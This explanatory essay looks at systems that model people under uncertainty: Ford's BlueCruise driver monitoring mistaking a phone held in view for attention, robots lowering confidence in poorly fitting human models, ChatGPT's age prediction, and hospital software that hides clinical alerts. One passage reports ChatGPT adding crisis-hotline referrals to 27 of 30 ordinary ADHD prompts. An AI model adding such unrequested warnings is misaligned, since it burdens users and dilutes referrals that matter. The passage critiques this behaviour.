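### A phone in front of the road

In the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded the driver looking at the windshield the whole time and rated them as attentive with high confidence. A running total of time spent looking away would have stayed at zero. The car had given one alert with a chime, 26 seconds before the crash, and the driver's eyes were back on the road within three seconds.

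The monitoring camera also saved a picture from two seconds before the impact. The driver was facing forward with both eyes open. Their left hand, near the top of the steering wheel, held a dark, rectangular object that looked like a phone and was mostly out of the frame.

The NTSB tested whether the software could have mistaken a look at a phone for a look at the road. At a Ford site in Michigan, investigators put a volunteer in a parked car of the same model and matched the seat, steering column and posture to the picture. A screen showed which zone the software assigned to each look. When the volunteer looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the software recorded a look at the instruments, which would have started the countdown. When the volunteer held a phone there, either upright or sideways, and looked at it, the software recorded a look at the windshield.

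The software was fairly good at measuring the volunteer's gaze direction. It correctly classified looks at markers on the lower windshield, and its classification wavered for only one of the looks at markers just below the windshield. But the phone was between the volunteer's eyes and the road, and the camera can't see what is between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield. Someone reading a message there can have the same gaze direction as someone watching traffic. The human model is misspecified because it treats the two as the same, however long the camera records.

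The test used one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, and only a few looks in each position. It shows that the mistake is possible, but not how often it happens on the road. The NTSB never got access to the driver's phone, so it describes phone use as likely.

Euro NCAP's tests might not catch this either. The draft includes a phone held in view of the windshield, but only to the left or right of the central area. A car could pass and still mistake a driver looking at a phone held straight ahead for one watching the road.

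### A safeguard that inattentive drivers can satisfy

BlueCruise depends most on its driver when a stopped car is ahead. Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars, causing the car to brake for no reason. The NTSB notes that the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so if emergency braking also failed, only the driver could prevent a crash.

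The monitoring system is supposed to make sure that the driver is ready to respond to a hazard, but it uses gaze direction as a proxy for attention. An inattentive driver can satisfy it by glancing quickly at the road or by holding a phone in their line of sight to the road. The system then wrongly classifies the driver as attentive and doesn't give the warning that might have prepared them.

Mistakes in the other direction are easier to correct, because a driver who gets a needless alert knows it is wrong and can stop it by looking at the road. When the software wrongly judges a driver to be attentive, it gives no alert, so nobody in the car learns about the mistake. The software's confidence ratings did not help, because they rated a judgment based on the same gaze data. Its confidence was medium to high in San Antonio and high in Philadelphia.

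A monitoring system's average error rate doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose a system checks distracted drivers repeatedly and misses 10% of them at each check. If the misses are random and independent, it will miss the same driver three times in a row only once in a thousand. But if it always misses the 10% of drivers whose habits satisfy the proxy, its error rate is still 10%, and those drivers never get a warning, no matter how many times it checks.

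Other proxies have the same weakness. Some earlier systems judged whether drivers were engaged only by the force they applied to the steering wheel. In a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla had steered itself for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone. Gaze is a better proxy because it shows whether someone could be watching the road, and the NTSB calls Ford's use of a camera an improvement. But gaze isn't the same as attention. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard ahead and still failed to act because they expected the car to respond.

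### How much the monitoring mattered

A better monitoring system might not have prevented either crash. The NTSB concluded that Ford's system did not effectively limit distraction, but it did not mention the monitoring in its statements of probable cause. In both cases, it named the driver's failure to respond as the main cause and attributed this partly to overreliance on the automation.

In Philadelphia, alcohol was a major factor. The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Cannabis may have impaired the driver further. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment, and even if it had detected the phone and alerted the driver to look up, the driver might have been too impaired to react in time.

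The Philadelphia driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. At 71 mph, a driver would have had at most five seconds to see the stopped Hyundai, and probably less, because a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved out of the way. At the 45 mph limit, the maximum would have been nearly eight seconds. The NTSB concluded that the car's warning and braking systems would also have been more likely to help at that speed, and criticized Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise so far above the limit.

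In San Antonio, the Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a highway, and the NTSB could not establish why. Its driver's blood alcohol level was probably above 0.3, which may explain the stop. Investigators found no sign that the Ford driver was drunk.

Both crashes were also probably beyond what the cars' emergency braking could handle. Ford said it would not expect systems of that generation to recognize a stationary car at night and at highway speed with enough confidence to brake. Consistent with this, the sensors in the Philadelphia crash picked up the Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required a 5. When these cars were built, the main US and European tests for braking behind a stopped car went no higher than about 50 mph. A new federal standard, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, will require them to avoid such collisions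 at up to 62 mph and at least start braking at up to 90 mph, including at night.

According to Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Oversight*, Ford responded that BlueCruise had no quality defects or equipment failures, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's claim about defects and failures is consistent with the NTSB's account of the monitoring. In San Antonio, the camera tracked the driver's eyes, the software detected each glance at the road, and the countdown reset as Ford had designed it to. A search for broken parts would not have found the problem, which was the rule that a glance at the road was enough to reset the countdown.

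The NTSB asked Ford to change its monitoring so that it warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. The request covers only new vehicles. The cars in both crashes were running BlueCruise 1.0. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that the latest version is 1.4 and that drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles.

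## How a system can notice that its model of a person does not fit

A system can rate its own confidence, as Ford's software did. It can also test its model of a person by predicting what they will do next and comparing the prediction with what they do.

The comparison doesn't help if the system only uses it to rank the explanations it already has. Suppose a robot assumes that a person in a room is walking to either the door or the desk. The person takes a step that has a probability of 0.02 if they are heading for the door and 0.01 if they are heading for the desk. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the robot should now give the door a probability of 67%, rising to 89% after three such steps. It becomes more confident in the door even though every step was unlikely under both goals and the person may be doing something else, such as looking for a dropped key.

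Confidence-aware prediction also allows for the possibility that none of the explanations is good. If a person's behavior is unlikely under all of them, the system lowers its confidence in the whole model.

### From an odd step to a wider berth

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) for a small quadcopter drone that crosses a room while a person walks through it. The drone uses the noisily rational model, and assumes that the person wants to reach a known place by the shortest route. The more a step adds to the total distance, the worse the model rates it.

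Fisac and colleagues use the rationality parameter β, which normally describes how rationally a person acts, to measure how well the model fits the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if a drone's model doesn't include the spill, the detour looks pointless. A low β therefore means that the model explains the person's behavior badly, whatever the reason.

The drone doesn't fix β in advance. It keeps a belief over about ten possible values, and after each observed action it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

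new belief in β ∝ P(observed action | β) × old belief in β.

Two values of β and three possible steps are enough to show how this works.

| | Straight on | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under high β | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability under low β | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Say the drone starts with equal belief in both values and the person steps left. The belief in low β rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 0.86. After a second step to the left it is 0.97. Confidence returns more slowly, because a straight step is fairly likely under either value. The belief in low β would fall back below one half only after five straight steps.

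How quickly the drone reacts also depends on its starting belief. A drone that was 99% sure of high β would need to see three sidesteps before it considered low β more likely. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief back toward equal probabilities, so that old evidence counts for less and a long stretch of predictable walking doesn't make the drone slow to react.

The drone then uses its belief to predict where the person could be at each future moment. Under high β the prediction is a narrow path to the goal, and under low β it spreads out in all directions. When planning its route, the drone rejects any point where the probability of a collision is above 1%. Suppose a possible route passes through the spot that the person would reach by stepping left twice more. If the drone assigned high β a probability of 100%, it would put the probability of the person going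 there at 0.25% and fly through. After the two earlier sidesteps, it puts that probability at almost 9% and has to go another way.

Wind and momentum push a real drone off its planned path, so the method adds a margin for the largest possible deviation. But it underestimates the risk of a whole route by counting only the risk at the worst point. A route with five points at 0.9% each would pass, although the total risk could be as high as 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to make up for this.

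If the drone doesn't know where the person is going, it keeps a joint belief over goals and values of β. The person looking for the key would then lower the drone's confidence in both the door and the desk. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) extends the idea to other prediction models. At full confidence, the robot uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and as confidence falls, it shifts them toward equal probability for every action.

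### Tests with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive drone with one that relied on its model, with β fixed at 10, and one that hardly relied on it, with β fixed at 0.05.

When people walked straight to a goal that the drones' model included, all three drones performed about equally well, so the adaptive drone's ability to lower its confidence in the model did not hurt its performance. When people had to avoid a spill that the model did not include, the adaptive drone kept farther away from them than the other two did and arrived sooner. In a third setting, people walked to two goals that the model included and then to one that it did not. All three drones kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

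Constant caution therefore worked less well than noticing when the model failed. But the two fixed values were extremes, and a moderate one might have come closer to the adaptive drone's performance. The people were also recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone as people sharing a room with it would.

### Learning less from a correction that makes no sense

In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the same parameter controls how much a robot arm learns from a person. The arm carries a cup, and its model of what people want is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the cup is to the table. At β = 0, every set of weights makes the person's behavior equally likely, so the behavior is no evidence for any of them and the robot keeps its earlier beliefs. (The researchers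 fix the overall size of the weights so that values of β are comparable.)

Twelve people first guided the robot's arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot identified the right feature with high confidence in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the model lacked, the robot's belief stayed spread over all the possible weights, and β was low.

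Corrections are harder, because the robot has to interpret a push while it is moving. A full update over weights and β would be too slow, so the robot instead checks how efficient the push was. It works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Suppose the squared strength of the actual push is 10. If that of the gentlest equivalent is 9, the difference is 1. If it is 2, the difference is 8 and β is one-eighth as large. Somebody who pushes a cup straight down probably wants it nearer the table. Twisting the cup upright may also lower it a little, but a far gentler push would have done that, so the person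 probably wasn't trying to lower it.

The robot then scales how much it learns from the push by the probability that its features explain the push. It estimates this probability for every correction, whereas Milli and colleagues' robot relies on a single trial period.

In a user study, 12 other people corrected the arm in four tasks. Each person worked with the robot that estimated β and with one that learned fully from every push. The robots' features included the one that needed correcting in only two of the tasks, and in those the two robots performed alike. In the other two, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement, and participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes.

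But participants did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because it had avoided learning the wrong lesson but still had not learned what they wanted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which introduced the method for corrections, acknowledges that the robot should ideally also identify the missing feature. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask when a misunderstanding would be critical.

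### Wrong explanations that fit

A low β shows that the model fits badly, but the model can still be wrong when β is high. Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position and repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the body. Some people happened to move the cup away from the laptop as well. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

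Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the system's confidence, because other people had carried the cup right past the laptop. Evidence can expose a wrong explanation in this way only if it varies. The system described earlier that mistook 99 days of dull work for enjoyment would have stayed confident throughout, because each day provided the same kind of evidence.

The extra features that Milli and colleagues recommended make a misfit harder to detect, because some wrong combination of features is then more likely to explain whatever the person does. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, and expect that detecting a misfit in a richer model will take much more data, and more varied data.

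A low β also doesn't show what is wrong. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path by that formula dropped to the table at once and stayed there. The robot had the right feature, but single demonstrations looked noisy, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly. It couldn't have told from β alone whether it was missing a feature or had a wrong assumption about how people pursue a feature it already had.

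### The time it takes to notice

In the worked example, a single sidestep raised the belief in low β to 0.86. A drone that reacted to every sidestep would detect a misfit quickly, but it would also react to 10% of the steps of a person whom the model describes perfectly. If it waited for two sidesteps in a row, false alarms would be much rarer, but it would react one step later.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures how long a detector for self-driving cars takes to flag that predictions no longer fit. The detector took 8.2 time steps on average when it had advance information about what the new behavior would look like, and 12.4 when it did not.

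The delay matters more at higher speeds. Fisac and colleagues' drone moved less than half a meter per second, while the Ford in San Antonio covered about 110 feet (34 meters) per second.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that moves through crowds and draws a circle around each predicted position of a pedestrian. If the pedestrian ends up outside the circle, the robot makes the next one larger; otherwise, it makes the next one slightly smaller. For the circles to contain the pedestrian 90% of the time, they must grow nine times as much after a miss as they shrink after a hit. This method needs no theory of what pedestrians want because it measures only how far off the predictions were.

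In the simulations, the robot collided with someone in 2.9% of runs. This rose to 12.8% when a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to twice the robot's top speed. The same change raised the rate for an earlier system, CrowdNav++, from 13.8% to 26.7%. But unfamiliar behavior isn't always harder to handle. When all the pedestrians followed a different rule for avoiding each other, collisions fell to about 1%.

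Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured how well such circles kept up when people streamed across the robot's route at about 1.8 meters per second, much faster than in training. The measurements were for predictions one step ahead, with a target of 90%.

| Time into the run | Pedestrians inside their circle | Average area of a circle |
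|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 88% | 0.10 m² |
| 10 seconds | 52% | 1.07 m² |
| 20 seconds | 91% | 2.06 m² |

At 10 seconds the circles were ten times as large as before and still missed almost half the pedestrians. The recovery may have come too late for many runs, since robots using this kind of method took an average of 17 to 19 seconds to reach their goal in this setting. A cap on the size of the circles may also explain part of the shortfall. Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of past errors, which raised the share of pedestrians covered at 10 seconds to 74%. Their robot still collided in 13% to 24% of runs in three kinds of unfamiliar crowd, compared with 2% in familiar ones.

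Designers can calculate some of these delays before anyone uses the system. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) computes the shortest and longest times a robot could take to learn a person's goal, given the behavior it might observe. If the longest time exceeds the time available to avoid a collision, the robot can't rely on learning the goal soon enough to keep people safe.

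### Confidence in a misread signal

All of these methods compare a prediction with sensor data. Fisac and colleagues' update treats the measured action as the person's actual action, which was reasonable in their tests because a motion-capture system tracked the walkers. Bobu and colleagues likewise assume that the robot has accurate positions for the person and the objects.

Comparing predictions with observed behavior can make things worse if the observations are wrong. Suppose a driver monitoring system used β and expected an attentive driver's gaze to be on the road in 90% of readings under high β and 50% under low β. The driver holds a phone in front of the windshield, and the camera records every look at it as a look at the road, as Ford's did in the NTSB's test. Each mistaken reading would match the system's prediction and raise its confidence in its model. Starting from equal belief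 in high and low β, five such readings would bring the belief in high β to 95%.

A separate check on the input can catch some of these cases. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that checks whether its camera images and the movements it tracks differ from those it was built on, and treats a missing person as unfamiliar input. By contrast, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's sensors can fail to detect people, in which case no circle can be drawn around them. But a misread signal can look normal, so a check for strange images might have found nothing wrong with the picture of the Philadelphia driver, for example.

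### What the system does with its doubt

Even a well-founded doubt about its model of a person helps only if the system can do something safer. A drone can often hover until a route opens up, but a car at highway speed can't wait in the same way.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version of Fisac and colleagues' method, run on a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people. This version could update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. With several people, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers freed up space by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still, but this reintroduced a fixed assumption that fails when someone suddenly sets off.

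One of the robot's two planners had a tenth of a second to find a route. If it found none without a likely collision, the robot kept following its previous route, which was based on older predictions. The researchers saw some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed.

Bobu and colleagues' robot arm also continues with its earlier plan when its model can't explain a push. That is sensible if the plan was good. But if someone pushes the arm away from a hot pan while it is carrying a cup, and its model has no feature for heat, the robot will have low confidence in its explanation of the push and move the cup back toward the pan. Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeys the person when it detects that its model may be wrong.

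### Whether language models notice

A chatbot can discover that its model of a user is wrong by asking a question, though it has no β that drops when the user does something unexpected. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, assuming that it will use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. Asking the user how they expected the payment to work would have revealed the mismatch.

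The study tested language models on planning puzzles with the same structure. Each model saw some of a person's goals, the plan the person expected, and the person's mistaken picture of the situation, and had to name all the goals, including the hidden ones. No model asked a question unless told to, although this is weak evidence about ordinary conversations because the prompt demanded an answer. The two models that finished most of the puzzles, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, got every goal right in only 1% to 52% of cases, depending on the model and the type of puzzle. They sometimes added goals that the person didn't have.

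Telling models to ask questions first helped considerably with some types of puzzle. But another language model played the user and answered from a full list of the goals. Real users may not realize which of their assumptions they need to mention.

A model can also have the right information about a user and fail to act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines what a person is trying to accomplish by sending a message. In six models, probes could recover this intent from internal activity even when the message didn't state it. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the default reply fit that intent only about 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Improving such a model's detection of intent would do little for its replies unless they also came to depend more on what it detects.

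## Which way to err when the prediction is uncertain

An AI system that is uncertain about a person can't always wait or ask before acting. A chatbot that can't tell whether a user is 15 or 25 must still follow either the rules for minors or the rules for adults. Its designers can't rule out mistakes, but they can decide whether it will more often treat adults as minors or minors as adults.

### A threshold from two costs

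Suppose a system can apply a protection, such as a content filter or a warning, and estimates the probability p that a person needs it. Protecting someone who doesn't need it costs C1. Failing to protect someone who does need it costs C2. If the system applies the protection, the expected cost is (1 − p)C1, because with probability 1 − p the protection was needless. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pC2. Protection is the cheaper choice when pC2 is larger than (1 − p)C1, which rearranges to

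p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so the system should act on whichever outcome is more likely. When missing protection is nine times as bad as needless protection, the threshold is 0.1, so the system should protect someone who has an 11% chance of needing it, even though most such people won't need it. In the earlier comparison of two driver-monitoring systems, a missed distraction did 100 times as much harm as a needless alert. A system with that ratio of harms should alert the driver whenever the probability of distraction is above about 1%.

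The formula assumes that the protection prevents all of the harm. If a filter prevents only half, the formula should use half of C2. With the nine-to-one ratio, this raises the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.18.

The formula also works only if p is accurate. Seconds before the crash, Ford's software rated the Philadelphia driver as attentive with high confidence, though the driver was probably looking at a phone. A lower threshold helps with people the system is unsure about, but it would have had to be extremely low to catch that driver.

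### How ChatGPT decides who is a minor

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Besides the times of use mentioned earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals how long the account has existed, how the person uses the service over time, and the age they gave. Because the stated age is only one signal, the system can class someone as a minor even if they signed up with an adult's date of birth.

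If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as gore, sexual or violent roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. Since August, these accounts have also had study tools, break reminders and additional parental controls, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

OpenAI's age-prediction system is supposed to apply the under-18 settings when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) explains that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. In the formula's terms, OpenAI considers C2 larger than C1 but does not say how much larger.

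The policy of restricting accounts when information is incomplete implies that missing a minor is much worse than restricting an adult. Suppose 5% of accounts belong to minors and the system knows nothing useful about a new account. The best estimate is then a 5% chance that the account belongs to a minor, and restricting it makes sense only if missing a minor is more than 19 times as bad as restricting an adult.

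The right threshold also depends on what adults can do with the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes a planned "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic text chats. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, partly because it expected minors to get around the protections. In early March the company postponed the launch indefinitely. Such a mode would make it worse to mistake a minor for an adult. If that mistake went from 9 times as bad as the reverse to 30 times as bad, the threshold should fall from 10% to about 3%, even if the age predictions stayed the same.

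### One million accounts

A hypothetical service has one million accounts, of which 50,000 belong to minors. Its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of the minors (its sensitivity) and 90% of the adults (its specificity). It therefore misses 5,000 minors and wrongly restricts 95,000 adults.

The table compares this predictor with three alternatives, counting each restricted adult as 1 unit of harm and each missed minor as 9. The "stricter predictor" is the same software with a lower threshold, which raises sensitivity to 96% and cuts specificity to 80%.

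| Policy | Adults restricted | Minors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nobody | 0 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| Restrict everybody | 950,000 | 0 | 950,000 |
| Original predictor | 95,000 | 5,000 | 140,000 |
| Stricter predictor | 190,000 | 2,000 | 208,000 |

About 68% of the accounts that the original predictor restricts belong to adults, because minors are a small share of the users. The restrictions are still worthwhile given the harm from each kind of error, since a restricted account has a 32% chance of belonging to a minor, well above the threshold of 10%.

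Erring further toward protection is not always better. The stricter predictor restricts another 95,000 adults to catch 3,000 more minors, or about 32 adults for each minor. That is worthwhile only if missing a minor is more than about 32 times as bad as restricting an adult.

OpenAI published no error rates when it announced the rollout. According to The Decoder, the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million. A system that classed everyone as a minor would misclassify no minors, so judging the quality of the predictions also requires the rate at which adults are misclassified.

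### Adults can complain about the error

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor is likely to find out, because OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify their age when an updated prediction moves their account into the teenage settings. The user takes a live selfie or uploads a government ID, depending on the country, through an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimate of their age.

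When a mistaken restriction is easy to correct, needless protection does less harm, which justifies a lower threshold. Suppose a restriction does an adult 1 unit of harm if it stays in place but only 0.1 if the adult verifies their age immediately. If 80% of adults do so, the average harm is 0.28, and with C2 at 9 the threshold drops from 10% to 3%. At that threshold, the invented service should restrict even a new account on which it has no information.

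People differ widely from the average, however. Some users object to the check itself. TechRadar quotes one who would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie, and reports that others worried the company might train its models on the images. Such people may find the correction worse than the restriction. Other users may be unable to use the check. In January OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age, but by November it warned on its help page that verification was not available for every account. It still guaranteed the check to adults who had lost the adult settings because of an updated prediction.

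### Nobody reports the minors it misses

A minor the system mistakes for an adult gets no email or prompt. They may have lied about their age, and if so they have no reason to complain. Parents can check the account's age category in its settings, but only if they have access to the account and think to look.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment the nonprofit published in October 2026, tested for this error. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission, and in some prompts they said they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage settings or asked for proof of age.

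The chatbot's replies sometimes referred to the user as a 13-year-old, but this information did not change the account's settings. Common Sense Media points out that this could mislead parents, who might see a reply suited to a 13-year-old and assume that the protections were on.

The test can't show how many minors the system misses, because it covered only a few accounts and the testers were playing a part. Some signals OpenAI uses, such as patterns of use over time, might also need more than a week to build up. But these were new accounts with conflicting evidence about age, so a system that defaults to protection should have protected them. Either the software predicted with high confidence that the users were adults, or it was not following the default that OpenAI had announced.

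A company is also more likely to learn about adults it wrongly restricted than about minors it missed. If 95,000 adults lose features and 5,000 minors keep them, nearly all of the complaints will come from the adults. The age checks mainly reveal the true ages of people the system classed as minors. A company that adjusted its threshold until complaints fell would restrict fewer adults and miss more minors, and its records would make this look like an improvement.

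### Software that hides warnings

ChatGPT is supposed to add protection when it is unsure. Some hospital software instead removes a warning when it predicts that the clinician will not respond. One example is the shingles vaccine system that Chen and colleagues tested in early 2019, which they describe as the first machine-learning model for suppressing alerts to be put into practice.

For each past visit, the training data recorded whether the clinician had interacted with the reminder or ordered the vaccine. Interacting included opening the order form, postponing the reminder, recording that the patient had refused, and overriding it, so a clinician who considered the reminder and overrode it counted as responsive. A clinician who read it and took no action got the same label as one who never noticed it, and the reminder was easy to miss because it appeared in a side tab.

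To set their threshold, the researchers ranked 12,980 past reminders by the model's score and found that clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 in the bottom half. They estimated that hiding this half would reduce vaccine orders by about 1%, which the team and clinical staff accepted. The researchers did not derive the threshold from how bad each of the two errors would be.

Clinicians had responded to only 15 of the reminders in the bottom half, or 0.23%, so hiding all of them is worthwhile unless losing one response is more than about 430 times as bad as showing one needless reminder.

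In the pilot, the software hid 44% of the reminders for scheduled appointments, and reminders shown per vaccine order fell from 18.5 to 10.9. Weekly orders hardly changed, but the counts varied too much from week to week for the pilot to confirm the estimated 1% loss, which would be about three orders a week. A true loss of 40 orders a week, or one in eight, would also fit the data.

In 2021, other researchers applied the idea to alerts that tell clinicians they are ordering a laboratory test the patient has already had. They trained a model on 60,399 alerts from eight hospitals to predict whether the clinician would cancel the test. By their calculation, using the model could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. If each extra test came from one hidden alert, about 1,700 of the hidden alerts would not have prevented a test. Hiding all of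 the alerts the model selected would then do more good than harm as long as an extra test was less than about 8.5 times as bad as a needless alert. An extra routine blood test may meet that condition, but the calculation used past records and assumed that clinicians would treat the remaining alerts as before.

### An ignored warning may still be right

The threshold formula requires the probability that the patient needs the protection. Both models instead predict how the clinician will respond, which is a poor proxy for need if clinicians ignore warnings for other reasons.

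The laboratory alerts show both kinds of reason. Clinicians were less likely to cancel a duplicate test if the patient's previous result had been abnormal. Repeating an abnormal test is often good medicine, so the alert was probably wrong in those cases. Clinicians were also less likely to cancel when handling the case outside a visit, for example by phone. A phone call doesn't make a duplicate test more useful, so the alert may have been right but easier to ignore. A model trained on clinicians' responses learns to hide alerts in both situations.

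In the shingles system, the clinician's history most influenced whether the software hid a reminder. The software could hide the reminder for one patient and show it for another of the same age, also due for the vaccine, because the first patient's doctor habitually ignored the reminders.

The benefit of showing a warning is the probability that the patient needs it, multiplied by the probability that the clinician will then act on it, multiplied by the harm it would prevent. A low chance of a response reduces that benefit, so a defender of these systems would be partly right to answer that hiding a warning nobody heeds does the patient no harm. But the benefit also depends on the other two factors.

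Suppose a doctor has a 2% chance of heeding each of two correct warnings, and each interruption does 1 unit of harm. Heeding the first warning would prevent 10 units of harm, so showing it prevents 0.2 units on average, less than the interruption causes. The second warning is about a dangerous combination of drugs, and heeding it would prevent 1,000 units, so showing it prevents 20 on average. A model that predicts only whether the doctor will heed a warning would give both the same score and hide both.

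When doctors very rarely respond to an important warning, that is also a sign that the hospital should deliver it differently, perhaps to a pharmacist or a nurse. If the software hides the warning, the patient still has the problem, and the hospital stops getting evidence that doctors were ignoring the warning.

Some research on hospital alarms uses a better label, which is whether the alarm was true, regardless of how staff responded. In a 2015 competition that Chen and colleagues describe, teams tried to reduce false alarms about abnormal heart rhythms in intensive care. The best models removed 80% of the false alarms and missed 1% of the true ones. But they needed 30 extra seconds of data, which may be too long a delay for a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm. Checking whether a patient needed a vaccine takes longer than checking whether one of these alarms was true, which helps explain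 why researchers use clinicians' clicks instead.

### How extra warnings weaken the rest

Showing every warning that might be useful is not a safe default either, because clinicians already override most medication alerts and adding more can worsen alert fatigue. At the hospital system where Chen and colleagues worked, the number of different alerts that could interrupt clinicians rose from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018.

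The threshold formula uses a fixed value for the harm done by each needless warning. In practice, a needless warning takes up a little time and can also make the next warning less effective.

Say a hospital shows doctors 1,000 warnings a week, of which 50 are vital, and they act on 40% of the vital ones, protecting 20 patients. The hospital then hides 500 warnings, including 5 vital ones by mistake. If doctors become more attentive to the rest and act on 60% of the remaining 45 vital warnings, they protect 27 patients. If they still act on 40%, they protect 18. Hiding the warnings helps only if doctors act on more than about 44% of the vital warnings that remain.

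The shingles pilot did not show such a rise. Clinicians responded to a larger share of the reminders they saw, but only because they saw fewer. The number of responses should have gone up if attention had recovered, but it went from about 1,162 a week to 1,118, a difference that could be due to chance. The pilot was a weak test because the software was on for only a week at a time and affected one of more than 100 kinds of alert. Chen and colleagues also warn that clinicians could get used to seeing fewer reminders and respond even less.

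The quality of the warnings may matter more than their number. Chen and colleagues cite one project that ranked drug alerts by severity. Clinicians then accepted alerts at a 50% higher rate, even though the number of alerts rose by 60%. In another project, simple rules that turned off irrelevant alerts and adjusted others by severity cut overrides from 33.6 to 4.6 per 100 orders. Other attempts to reduce unnecessary alerts had limited or mixed results.

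Chatbots can produce needless warnings too. Common Sense Media used teenage accounts to send ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its clinical experts thought none of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. Yet among the prompts about depression that did call for help, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% before the August launch to 3% after it. A teenager who sees referrals in answers to everyday questions may stop reading them before one matters. Making the chatbot more cautious across the board would add to the needless referrals, whereas the depression replies needed hotlines better targeted to the prompts that called for them.

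### Learning from warnings that nobody sees

When software hides a reminder, nobody can observe how the doctor would have responded to it, so a prediction that was once correct can persist after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a clinic runs out of a vaccine for several months. Its doctors ignore the reminders to give it, and the software learns to hide most of them. When new supplies arrive, the doctors would welcome the reminders but rarely see one. If the software also counts hidden reminders as ignored when it retrains, its estimate of how likely doctors are to act on them will fall further.

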